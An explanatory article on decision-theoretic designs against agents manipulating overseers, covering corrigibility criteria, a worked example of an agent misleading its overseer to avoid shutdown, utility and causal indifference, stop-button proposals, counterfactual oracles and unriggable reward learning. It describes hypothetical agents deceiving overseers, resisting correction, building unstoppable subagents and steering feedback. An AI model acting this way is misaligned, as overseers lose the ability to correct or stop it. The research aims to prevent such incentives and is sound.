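# Decision-theoretic designs that prevent agents from manipulating their overseers

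## Why an agent would influence the people who oversee it

An AI agent is a program that takes actions to reach a goal. People who deploy one usually keep the right to interrupt it by giving it new instructions, changing its goal or switching it off. Whoever holds that right is the agent's overseer. The right protects overseers only as long as they use it on their own judgement, and an agent that writes their reports, answers their questions or chooses what they see can affect that judgement. If being stopped would keep the agent from reaching its goal, the agent gains by making a stop less likely. Decision theory, the study of how to choose between actions with uncertain results, can be used to describe that gain exactly. Since about 2010, researchers have also used it to design agents that have nothing to gain in this way.

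### Agents, goals and correction

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) defines agents as systems that optimise an objective function in an environment. In decision theory, the objective is a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for the outcomes the agent is built to bring about. An agent rarely knows what an action will lead to, so it ranks actions by expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability given the action.

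The words "given the action" matter because an action can change the probability of an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he may as well not study. His mistake is to treat the probability of passing as fixed when studying would raise it. An agent deciding what to tell its overseer avoids this mistake by taking into account that what it says changes the probability of being stopped. It can reason this way without fearing shutdown or resenting correction.

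Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) formulated the problem in *Corrigibility*, and most later work uses their formulation. They consider an agent that maximises a utility function U. The agent will usually score higher on U if it keeps maximising U, so it has a reason to stop its programmers from replacing U. This holds even when the agent knows that the programmers made a mistake and meant to give it U*, because switching to U* would score poorly on U. If the programmers believe that U and U* are the same, they will leave the agent alone, so the agent has a reason to deceive them.

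Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction, and they set four minimum criteria:

1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. The agent does not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers. *This is the criterion against manipulation.*
3. The agent tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
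4. The agent preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems, so any agent it creates must be corrigible too.

Manipulation here means using deception, pressure or withheld information to influence the overseer's beliefs, wishes or instructions. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) similarly describes threats, deception and withheld information as the main worry when a powerful agent could be shut down.

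Soares and colleagues reject the obvious remedy of adding a penalty for deception to the utility function. The agent would still have the same reason to change the programmers' beliefs, and it would look for ways to do so that fall outside the programmers' definition of deception. Soares and colleagues argue that nobody should build a system that runs this search, even if the search would fail. They compare the penalty to fixing a toaster design that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

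Soares and colleagues are equally doubtful about making the agent uncertain of its own goal. Suppose the programmers tell it to maximise people's internal satisfaction, whatever that turns out to be, and expect to correct it by saying when they are dissatisfied. The agent would have a reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it from drugging people. Soares and colleagues want an agent that never has an incentive to manipulate. To study a simple case, they reduce correction to a button that turns the agent off. The shutdown problem is how to design a useful agent that shuts down when told to and does not try to prevent or cause the instruction.

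### A report to the overseer

A small example shows where the incentive comes from. An agent is working on a task that pays it 10 if the overseer leaves it running and 0 if the overseer stops it. Before the overseer decides, the agent files a report on the work. After an honest report the overseer stops it with probability 0.5, and after a misleading report with probability 0.1. A misleading report takes effort and costs the agent 1, whatever the overseer then does. The expected utilities are:

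- honest report: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5
- misleading report: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 − 1 = 8

The agent misleads the overseer, and its expected-utility calculation leaves out the overseer's reasons for stopping it. Suppose that after an honest report the overseer stops the agent exactly when the work has gone wrong, and that after a misleading report the overseer stops only one in five of those bad runs and no good ones. The misleading report then lets four out of five bad runs continue, and the agent's utility function does not account for this.

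In general, an agent gains by misleading its overseers whenever the drop in the probability of being stopped, multiplied by the difference in utility between running and being stopped, is larger than the utility it loses by misleading them. Here the agent gains 0.4 × 10 = 4 and loses 1. With the other numbers unchanged, it would still mislead them at any loss below 4. At a loss of 1, it would mislead them as long as the difference between running and being stopped was more than 2.5.

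Soares and colleagues prove a similar result for a model with three steps, in which the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or do not, and the agent acts again. For any action that makes a press less likely but carries a utility penalty, the agent prefers that action to its default if the utility of shutting down is low enough. (Their model applies the penalty only when the agent continues, which would put the misleading report at 8.1 instead of 8.) Conversely, if the utility of shutting down is high enough, the agent will accept a penalty to get the button pressed, possibly by doing harm on purpose to alarm the programmers.

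They also point out that an action can fit the description and still be innocent. An agent might take extra trouble to make sure that a program it has built is corrigible, and the programmers, reassured, might not press the button. The arithmetic gives the agent a reason to influence the overseer, whether this way or by lying, and its choice depends on how much effort each kind of influence takes and how well it works.

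The fall from 0.5 to 0.1 assumes that a person is easy to sway, which some evidence supports. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems shifted people's views on British policy questions 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did, and that the people they persuaded were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The participants were recruited for an online survey and were not trained overseers, and most of the effect had faded months later. However, an agent trying to avert one stop instruction only needs the effect to last until the overseer has decided.

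### Drawing the example as a causal diagram

Most of the designs depend on distinguishing the routes by which an action affects the agent's utility. A causal influence diagram shows these routes. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines the diagram as a set of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Each node is a decision, a utility, or some other variable. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it chooses, and any other arrow shows a direct causal influence.

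The report example needs four nodes:

- report → overseer's instruction → shutdown → utility
- report → utility

The report is the agent's decision. The upper path runs through the overseer, and the lower path shows what the agent loses by misleading the overseer. No arrow enters the report because, in this simple version, the agent observes nothing beforehand. The instruction and the shutdown have separate nodes, as in Carey and Everitt's model of the problem, because an agent may ignore an instruction to stop, or may have set up other programs that keep running after it stops.

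Arrows in a causal model represent causation, not just correlation. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) illustrates the difference with a garden sprinkler that is on half the time. The grass is healthy with probability 0.9 when the sprinkler is on and 0.1 when it is off. Someone who sees healthy grass should conclude that the sprinkler is on with probability 0.9, but someone who lays healthy turf by hand learns nothing about the sprinkler, so their probability stays at 0.5. Laying the turf is a do-intervention, written do(grass = healthy). It sets a variable directly and cuts it off from its usual causes, while the rest of the model works as before. Interventions still affect variables downstream, so turning the sprinkler on by hand makes the grass healthy with probability 0.9.

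The same is true in the report example. Suppose an observer thinks an honest and a misleading report are equally likely. Learning that the overseer ordered a stop raises the observer's probability that the report was honest from one half to five sixths, because honest reports lead to stops more often. If a third party forces the instruction to be "stop", the probability stays at one half.

Forcing the instruction also changes the agent's calculation. With do(instruction = continue), an honest report is worth 10 and a misleading one 9. With do(instruction = stop), they are worth 0 and −1. The honest report is worth 1 more in both cases because the misleading report still carries a penalty but can no longer affect the instruction.

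### The instrumental control incentive

Everitt and colleagues turn this into a general definition. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if its choice matters to its utility by way of X. To check, take the agent's best policy and work out its expected utility. Then let X alone take the value it would have had under some other decision d, and keep everything else as it was. In symbols, the incentive exists if, for every optimal policy,

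E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U],

where both expectations take as given whatever the agent observed before deciding. In the report example the best policy is to mislead, for an expected utility of 8. Now keep the misleading report and its cost, but let the overseer respond as if the report had been honest. The expected utility falls to 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. The agent therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the overseer's instruction, and half of what it expects to gain depends on it. Everitt and colleagues bring the computer scientist Stuart Russell's worry, that an advanced system would manipulate its overseer to obtain reward, under the same definition.

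They also prove that this can be checked from the diagram alone: a diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable if and only if a directed path, one that follows the arrows, runs from the decision through that variable to utility. Both the instruction and the shutdown lie on such a path.

Saying that a diagram "admits" an incentive means that some choice of numbers for the diagram produces it, not that every choice does. If the agent's reward were 10 whether or not the overseer stopped it, the incentive to influence the instruction would vanish, even though the arrows would be the same. A path in the diagram therefore shows only that the incentive is possible, though a missing path proves that it is absent.

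An agent can also have this incentive without being disposed to deceive. If misleading the overseer reduces the agent's payoff by 5 instead of 1, a misleading report is worth only 4, so the agent tells the truth and expects 5. It still has an incentive to influence the instruction, because it would expect 9 if it reported honestly and the overseer responded as though to a misleading report. The agent is honest because of the larger deduction, and a small enough deduction would change its choice. An agent may also act on this incentive through honest persuasion, which the definition does not distinguish from deceit.

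In other cases the definition is too narrow because it leaves out side effects, which are results the agent did not aim at. Carey notes that a system that recommends videos may change its users' preferences without any incentive to do so, because the videos they most like to click on also happen to be persuasive.

Whether an agent has an incentive to influence something can depend on where the analyst draws the agent's boundary. Carey considers a program that learns to collect reward over two time steps. If the whole program counts as the agent, the state of the world at the second step affects its reward, so the program can have an incentive to shape that state. If only the inner routine that picks the highest-scoring action counts, the effect on the world is a side effect, even though the machine is physically the same. Conclusions drawn from a causal diagram are therefore only as reliable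 as its assumptions, and the diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is.

### Two rules for choosing

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the action whose causal consequences have the highest expected utility. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) writes this quantity as E[U | do(D = d)], the expected utility when an intervention sets the decision D to the action d. Evidential decision theory uses E[U | D = d] instead, the expected utility given the news that the agent has taken action d.

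The two rules can differ when an action is evidence of something it does not cause. In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque one holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time has already put the million in if it predicted that the agent would take only the opaque box. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box, because the expected payoff is $990,000, against $11,000 for taking both. CDT recommends taking both, because the choice cannot change what is already in the boxes and the transparent box adds $1,000 either way.

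In the report example, both standard rules recommend misleading the overseer, because the report causes the overseer's response. Switching from one rule to the other therefore does not remove the motive to mislead. The designs that follow instead change what the agent values, which effects of its actions it counts, or what it owes the overseer.

Utility indifference compensates the agent when the overseer stops it, so that it loses no utility by being stopped. Under causal indifference, the agent plans for both instructions, to stop and to continue, as if each were set by a do-intervention, so it gains nothing by affecting which one it receives. A path-specific objective counts an action's effects only along permitted causal paths, and can exclude paths through the overseer. Under lonely causal decision theory (LCDT), the agent decides as if its present choice affects neither other agents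 nor its own future self. Shutdown instructability, Carey and Everitt's proposal, requires the agent to obey shutdown instructions, to be safe to shut down, and to keep the overseer vigilant. A vigilant overseer asks for shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse in expectation. Under Preferences Only between Same-length Trajectories (POST), the agent has preferences only between histories of the same length.

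## Making the agent indifferent to the stop instruction

If an agent's score is the same whichever instruction it receives, it has no reason to give up points to change the instruction. In the report example, a stop lowers the agent's score by 10. If the designers add those 10 points back whenever the agent is stopped, a misleading report only lowers its score by 1, so it tells the truth.

With this approach, designers don't have to foresee how the agent might manipulate people. Unlike an agent penalized for deception, an indifferent agent gains nothing from changing the instruction by any method, including methods nobody has thought of. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) add in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* that designers can apply the method to a reward function too complicated for them to understand, and that the indifference should persist even in an agent far more capable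 than the people who control it.

### Compensating the agent for a stop

Stuart Armstrong proposed utility indifference in a 2010 technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute. The simplest way to compensate an agent is to give it a fixed utility when the overseer stops it. In the example of the agent's report to its overseer, a utility of 10 works only while running is also worth 10. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery. If the winnings raise the value of running to 20, an honest report is worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 15 and a misleading one 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 18, so the agent misleads the overseer again. If the value of running falls well below 10, the agent has a reason to provoke a stop.

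The payment therefore has to change with the agent's prospects. Let H = 1 stand for the instruction to continue and H = 0 for the instruction to stop. R_N is the agent's normal reward, and R_S is the shutdown reward, which it pursues after a stop instruction. The agent takes a first action a, receives the instruction, and then acts again. Soares and colleagues give it this utility:

- if H = 1: R_N
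- if H = 0: R_S + f(a), where f(a) = E[R_N | H = 1; a] − E[R_S | H = 0; a]

The first part of f pays the agent what it would have expected if the overseer had let it continue, which removes the reason to prevent a stop. The second part takes away what the agent expects to earn by shutting down, which removes the reason to cause one. In the report example, R_S is 0 after an honest report and −1 after a misleading one. The compensation is 10 for both reports (10 − 0 and 9 + 1), and the expected utilities are:

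- honest report: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0 + 10) = 10
- misleading report: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−1 + 10) = 9

After each report the agent expects as much from a stop as from continuing, so the chance of a stop no longer affects the totals. Soares and colleagues prove that this holds generally, and that the agent's expected utility for any first action is E[R_N | H = 1; a]. They also prove that the agent obeys a stop instruction, because once it arrives no later action can change f(a), and the agent does best by maximising R_S.

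The agent therefore chooses its first action exactly as if it were maximising R_N and were certain that no stop instruction would come, whether or not it believes this. Armstrong and O'Rourke explain the equivalence with a coin toss. An agent that is certain a coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds. So will an agent that is unsure how the coin will land but receives the same fixed reward whenever it lands heads, because losing the bet doesn't reduce its reward.

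Armstrong and O'Rourke also apply compensation to a robot with two jobs. At a concert, the robot first gives wristbands to people who are old enough to drink, and later sells drinks to anyone wearing one. Half the guests are old enough, and the robot can tell by looking two times out of three. Staff check one guest in a hundred, and the robot loses 1 if it made a mistake. A robot that adds up the rewards from both jobs gives everyone a wristband, because this earns an average of 0.99 per guest, compared with about 0.50 for giving wristbands only to people who look old enough. A corrective reward, given between the two jobs, cancels what the robot would gain from the extra drinks. The robot then gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, and still serves everyone who has one.

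The correction is fragile because the robot would lose nothing by deleting it. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest cancelling slightly less than the full gain to make the correction more stable.

Laurent Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) applies the same idea to agents that learn over many steps while an overseer sometimes interrupts them. An interruption changes what the agent does but not how it is rewarded. The agent could still learn to avoid or seek interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning, a standard way of learning the value of actions from experience, already avoids this problem, and that a related method, Sarsa, avoids it with a small change.

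### What a compensated agent neglects

An agent that plans as if no stop will come does nothing to prepare for one. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that begins a construction project and writes the software for the heavy machinery. It could make the machines halt safely when someone presses the agent's shutdown button. Suppose the effort of doing so lowers its normal reward from 10 to 9, and the shutdown reward includes a penalty of 1,000 if the machines keep running after a stop. The agent still leaves the machines unconnected to the button, because f(a) cancels the penalty in full and leaves only the difference between 10 and 9. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however little effort the connection takes and however large the penalty is.

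An indifferent agent has no reason to make sure that its subagents, the programs or machines it sets up to act for it, stop when it does. This is the subagent problem, and stopping the agent may achieve little if its subagents keep running. The agent also has no reason to maintain anything else that matters only during shutdown, such as the wire to the button, or to keep its shutdown routine when it rewrites its own code. Soares and colleagues think this failure will be hard to fix because the refund is central to the method. They also point out that designers want the agent to act exactly like an R_N maximiser until someone presses the button, yet want it to keep the button working, and that these goals conflict.

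A second failure brings back the motive to manipulate. The agent maximises E[R_N | H = 1; a], the average over only the cases where the overseer lets it continue, so it can raise this average by getting itself stopped in the bad cases. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent earns 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the coin, the average is 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the stop button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, and the average is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm has no effect on the coin.

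An agent that could not reach its own stop button might commit itself to doing something destructive if it had bad luck, so that its overseers would stop it. If the overseers tended to stop it after what it considered good news, it would have a reason to change them so that they let it continue.

The result also depends on when the designers calculate the compensation. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Carey examines a simple version that gives the agent whatever reward it expects once it has reached the button. An agent that expects more reward from never reaching the button can still gain by avoiding it, or by turning itself into an agent without a button. Carey suggests giving the agent the reward it would have expected if it had avoided shutdown. According to Soares and colleagues, the version in Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015) avoids the subagent problem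 but still leads the agent to take bad gambles, because the agent acts as if it held false beliefs.

### Planning for both instructions

Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might stop the agent from building the arm. In *Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference*, Taylor (2016) analysed a design that uses this reasoning. Carey and Everitt call the design causal indifference.

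Taylor imagines a three-sided die that has a tiny chance of triggering a mechanism that holds the button up, and an equally tiny chance of triggering one that pushes it down. Otherwise the button works as usual. The agent can see the button but not the die. It gets its normal reward only if the first mechanism has acted, and its shutdown reward only if the second has. In both cases, nothing the agent does to the button or the overseer can change the button's position, so it gains nothing by trying. It also can't tell whether the mechanism or a person pushed the button down, so it shuts down either way.

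The die imitates a do-intervention. Carey and Everitt leave it out and have the agent choose the policy that maximises

E[R_N | do(H = 1)] + E[R_S | do(H = 0)].

The agent works out each reward as if someone had set the matching instruction, and adds the two. In the report example:

- honest report: 10 + 0 = 10
- misleading report: 9 + (−1) = 8

The difference is 2, compared with 1 under utility indifference, because the agent counts the cost of misleading the overseer once for each instruction.

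The second term gives the agent a reason to prepare for shutdown. If it connects the heavy machinery to the button, it scores 9 + 0 = 9. If it does not, it scores 10 − 1,000 = −990, because no compensation offsets the penalty. The agent also no longer gains from building the arm, because with the instruction set to "continue", the coin still lands heads half the time and the agent expects 5 from the coin with or without the arm.

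Taylor adds that the agent will gather resources before the instruction comes and put off important decisions until afterward, when it knows which goal to pursue. Taylor also lets the two terms have different weights. If nearly all the weight is on the normal reward, the result is a variant of utility indifference.

Taylor identifies two problems with the design. The first is that the agent makes bad bets. Because it plans with do-interventions, the agent treats the instruction as unrelated to anything the overseer is visibly about to do. Suppose the overseer is reaching for the button, and someone offers the agent a bet that pays 2 if the button isn't pressed and costs 1 if it is. If the agent gives both outcomes equal weight and values the money equally in both, it accepts, although it will almost certainly lose.

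*Stop buttons and causal graphs*, a forum post, independently proposes the same design and describes the same blindness. The agent ignores a hand moving towards the button and will not avoid standing on a button left on the floor.

The other problem is that the agent has a reason to keep people from resisting, perhaps by manipulating them. When it plans for "continue", it considers cases in which people press the button and the button does not go down. Those people might then try to stop the agent by other means, such as bombs, which would reduce its normal reward. The design cuts the path from the agent's actions to the button, but the overseers' wish to stop the agent can still affect its reward by other paths.

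### When the two methods work

Carey and Everitt prove that each method works under certain conditions. In both proofs, the shutdown reward is 0 if the agent and all its subagents shut down, and −k otherwise, where k is a number the designers choose. As before, a vigilant overseer asks for shutdown whenever it is needed.

| | Utility indifference (Proposition 16) | Causal indifference (Proposition 17) |
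|---|---|---|
| Vigilance | The overseer is vigilant under every policy whose first step maximises E[R_N \| H = 1] | The overseer is vigilant under every optimal policy, once k is large enough |
| Ability to obey | After every such first step, the agent can still obey any stop instruction it actually receives | At least one policy obeys |
| Chance of each instruction | Both instructions are possible under every policy | No condition |
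| Safety of shutdown | Shutdown is safe under every policy | Shutdown is safe under every optimal policy, once k is large enough |
| What follows for some k | The agent obeys the stop instructions that actually occur | The agent would also obey a stop instruction set by intervention |

In both columns, shutdown is safe if the overseer's expected utility is at least zero when the agent shuts down.

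The condition on the ability to obey is needed because of the subagent problem. Utility indifference gives the agent no reason to keep itself stoppable, so Proposition 16 has to assume that the agent's first step never makes obedience impossible. Proposition 17 assumes only that some policy obeys, because the penalty k leads the agent to choose one that does.

The proof of Proposition 17 also shows how large k may have to be. Suppose the best normal reward the agent can get is 10, and the most obedient of the policies that sometimes disobey fails to shut down one time in a hundred. The proof then requires k to be more than 2 × 10 / 0.01 = 2,000, so that no gain in normal reward can make up for disobeying. Such a strong motive to stay stoppable may also cause problems. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent that preserved its shutdown behaviour no matter what could waste resources repeatedly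 checking that it was able to shut down.

Both propositions assume that an indifferent agent leaves the overseer vigilant. Carey and Everitt call this a bridging assumption, and neither proof derives it from how the agent makes decisions. An overseer could be vigilant without knowing anything by always asking for shutdown, but an overseer who wants useful work from the agent needs to know what it is doing. An indifferent agent has no reason to tell them. In the report example, the agent is honest only because misleading the overseer takes more effort. If honesty took more effort, an agent using either method would choose the misleading report, and Carey and Everitt construct a counterexample in which agents using either method manipulate the overseer.

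### Changing what people want in the agent's model

Taylor's second problem arises because the agent considers cases in which people try to stop it and the button fails. *Stop button* (2021), a forum post that proposes a causal solution, intervenes one step earlier, on whether people try to press the button at all. Let B measure whether the button gets pressed and the agent shuts down soon afterwards, and let V be the agent's original utility. The agent maximises

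B_s + V_f,

where s is the counterfactual in which a person tries to press the button and f is the one in which nobody tries. When the agent works out V, nobody has pressed a button that failed, so it has no angry people to pacify. When it works out B, it scores well only if the person succeeds, so it has a reason to keep the button working and within reach. It has little reason to press the button itself. Doing so would end its work in f, and in s someone is already trying to press it.

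The author lists several flaws. The agent cannot be sure that a person who wants to press the button will succeed, since they might die on the way. It would therefore watch people for signs that they wanted to stop it, and then press the button for them. It would also want to keep people alive so that they could reveal their wishes, possibly in conditions worse than death. If everyone's wishes count, the agent can work only when nobody on Earth wants to stop it. The subagent problem also returns, because B depends only on whether the agent itself shuts down, not on whether the plans it has set in motion also stop.

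A critic in the comments extended the subagent problem, arguing that the agent could build a copy of itself without a button and then press its own button, which would satisfy both parts of its utility function. The author agreed that the agent had a reason to delegate its work, and thought solving this would require a separate measure of the agent's impact on the world.

The critic also argued that the agent would want to find out whether it was in s or f, and could do so by frightening people and seeing whether they reached for the button. The author replied that the agent would train only on simulations in which its behaviour never affected people's wish to stop it, so it would not expect to learn anything by frightening them. The two also debated how these simulations should handle people who change their minds.

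The critic reduced the proposal to a simpler one. The agent is certain that a random process beyond its influence determines how much people want to stop it, and it aims to shut down if that wish ever passes a threshold. The critic could not quickly find a way to break this version and called it progress. Its weakness is that the agent's certainty is false. The critic noted that someone could win money from the agent by betting that people would want to stop it as soon as it started acting frighteningly, which is a version of Taylor's first problem.

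*Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility* (2021), a follow-up to the stop-button proposal by the same author, suggests rewarding the agent for a causal connection between what people want and what happens, instead of for the outcomes. This is meant to give people more control than just choosing whether to stop the agent.

### Giving each instruction a veto

In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) return to intervening on the button but combine the two cases differently. Their agent contains two decision-makers, which they also call subagents, though these are parts of the agent and not machines it builds. One maximises normal utility given do(button = unpressed), and the other maximises shutdown utility given do(button = pressed). Both use the agent's observations. They must agree on an action at each step, and if either vetoes it, the agent takes a default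 action.

Neither decision-maker gains by influencing the button, because each plans as if the button's position were already set. The veto also changes how the agent weighs its two goals. Causal indifference adds the two rewards together, so a large gain in normal reward can outweigh a bad shutdown if k is too small. Under Wentworth and Lorell's design, the shutdown decision-maker can veto the plan to leave the heavy machinery unconnected, however much normal reward it would bring, and will do so if the default action is better for shutdown.

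The veto does not resolve Taylor's objections. The decision-maker that assumes an unpressed button still ignores a hand reaching for the button when predicting whether the button will go down. It also still has a reason to pacify people who might try to stop it another way after the button failed. The shutdown decision-maker could veto this manipulation, but has a reason to only if the manipulation would make shutdown go worse when the button works.

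The choice of default action is also difficult. If the default is to do nothing, the shutdown decision-maker may prefer it to any ambitious plan, because an idle agent is easy to shut down, and so could veto most useful work. If the default is very bad for shutdown, the same decision-maker will accept risky plans to avoid it. Doing nothing may also be unsafe. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that suddenly stops controlling heavy machinery could endanger people nearby.

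## Ignoring effects that pass through the overseer

Utility indifference compensates the agent for being stopped, and causal indifference has it plan for both instructions. Designers can also keep the same payoffs but change which effects of an action count towards them. They score each action using the reaction the overseer would have had without that action, so the agent gains nothing by influencing the reaction. The designers then have to define "without that action" and find out how the overseer would have behaved.

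### An oracle scored only when nobody reads its answer

The simplest case is an oracle, an AI system that can do nothing except answer questions. An oracle can still have a motive to manipulate people, because they act on its answers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes the worst case, in which at least one possible answer would lead people to release the oracle, and release would bring it the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle that could find such an answer would give it.

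The counterfactual oracle receives a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Each time it answers, there is a small chance that a random event, called an erasure, will prevent anyone from reading the answer.

- If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of 0, and people then read the answer.
- If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits to see what happens in the world and scores the answer against it.

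Let F be the quantity in question, o the oracle's answer, and I_E a variable that is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o),

where S is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is highest when o is the value the oracle really expects. One such rule is −(F − o)². An answer that talks people into releasing the oracle earns nothing, because people can only be talked into something by an answer they read. The oracle does best by reporting E[F | E], the value it expects if nobody sees its answer.

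Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the forecast was erased before anyone read it, a company made a fixed profit between 0 and 25. If the forecast was published, the company made 70 per cent of that figure plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would otherwise have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, but training did not reward the network for giving it. The network's error fell to zero on the erased forecasts and stayed above zero on the published ones. Readers therefore learn what would have happened without the forecast, which may not be what they wanted to know.

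The design also limits people to questions whose answers the automated system can check, and the oracle must not be able to manipulate that system. For example, if people ask whether a medical treatment works, someone has to test the treatment after every erasure without having seen the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. The first oracle might expect people to read the second one's answer, and its forecast would then describe a world that an oracle had influenced.

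Separate organisations could cause the same problem by running oracles with unrelated erasures, because people would still read the other oracles' answers whenever one was erased. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a forum post, argues that counterfactual oracles are safer only to the degree that they make a model blind to the consequences of its predictions, and that this depends on the counterfactual the designers choose, how the model represents it internally, and how several oracles interact.

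### Two predictors in competition

Decision-makers often want forecasts for several actions when they can take only one. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 per cent without extra care and 20 per cent with it. If a predictor reports 90 per cent, the patient gets extra care and the risk falls to 20 per cent, so the forecast is badly wrong. The predictor scores best by reporting exactly 70 per cent, because the patient then gets no extra care and the forecast is as close as possible to the actual risk of 90 per cent.

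The unit could ask for two forecasts instead, one for each choice. Suppose it scores the predictor by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. If the predictor is honest about both choices, the unit provides extra care and the expected score is

0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.8 × ln 0.8 ≈ −0.50.

If the predictor claims that 95 per cent of patients die with extra care, the unit withholds it, and nobody ever tests the false forecast. The honest forecast of 90 per cent then earns

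0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 ≈ −0.33.

The predictor scores better by lying, because the outcome is easier to predict with a 90 per cent chance of death than with a 20 per cent chance. Hudson credits Othman and Sandholm (2010) with the general result that, if a decision-maker always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can reliably make honesty the best policy for a single predictor. A rule that favoured good outcomes might do so, but the designers would have to specify how good each outcome is.

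Hudson avoids the impossibility by using at least two predictors and rewarding each one with its own score minus the average score of the others. If one predictor steers the unit towards an easier case, the others' scores rise too, so the difference stays the same. The unit also judges each action by the most favourable forecast any predictor gives for it. In the example, an honest rival reports that 20 per cent of patients die with extra care, so the unit provides it. The liar then scores 0.2 × ln 0.95 + 0.8 × ln 0.05 ≈ −2.41 and its rival scores −0.50, so the liar's reward is about −1.9.

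Hudson proves that in every equilibrium (where no predictor can gain by changing only its own report), the decision-maker takes the action they would choose if they knew the true probabilities. Hudson also proves that only zero-sum rules of this form can achieve this. The result is weaker for actions the decision-maker doesn't take, because a predictor can't gain by lying about them but may not be penalized for it. The proof assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities.

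In a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson trained predictors that could learn to influence the choice of action. Without competition, they learned to steer the decision-maker towards predictable actions, and the decision-maker's utility stopped improving early in training. Utility kept rising when each predictor competed against a copy of itself or against a slightly different prediction from the same model. Competition also reduced steering in predictors that had already learned it.

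### Learning a goal without steering the teacher

Many agents learn their goals from human feedback, which gives them another reason to influence people. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that can carry rocks and diamonds to a goal area but doesn't know which of them its user wants. It can ask an expert, who will tell it the truth, or a fool, who will approve of everything. An agent that believes all feedback usually gets more reward by asking the fool and delivering both rocks and diamonds.

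One remedy is to reward the agent according to what the user actually wants, and to have it treat feedback only as evidence of that. The agent never observes the user's wishes directly, so it estimates them with Bayes' rule. A Bayesian agent can't plan to shift its own beliefs in a chosen direction, because the average of the beliefs it might end up with, weighted by their probabilities, equals its present belief whatever it does. For example, if it knows that someone always approves, it learns nothing from that person's approval.

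This works only if the designers tell the agent how feedback relates to wishes. The agent can't learn the relation from data, because it never sees the wishes. If the designers mistakenly treat the fool and the expert as equally credible, the agent may ask both and average their answers.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) define the property more exactly in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. In their example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent advises. A child told to become a banker gets a reward of 10 for being one, and a child told to become a doctor gets a reward of 1 for being one. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. The child would ask the mother even if doing so reduced the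 reward by 1, for a total of 9, although that reduction makes the outcome worse under either goal.

A process is unriggable if the agent's actions can't change the probability-weighted average of the reward functions it might end up with. The agent can still manipulate such a process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the goal, so that it is rewarded when the other side wins. Whether or not it does, there is an even chance that it will be rewarded for a white win, so the process is unriggable. The agent reverses the goal anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

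An uninfluenceable process rules this out, because the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can't affect. If the parents are certain to agree, for example, asking either of them only reveals a fact that was already settled. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that the converse holds on average if the set of possible environments is large enough.

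They also show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable, using the example of a reward function written in an envelope. An agent told to maximise whatever someone will write in the envelope an hour from now can write the message itself, but it gains nothing by doing so if it is told to maximise what someone would have written had nobody switched it on. Everitt and Hutter give a similar design, in which people specify a safe policy and the agent predicts what feedback they would have given if that policy had been in control. The agent then uses this prediction to score its actual results. In their example, the safe policy stays in the half of the map where it can meet only the expert.

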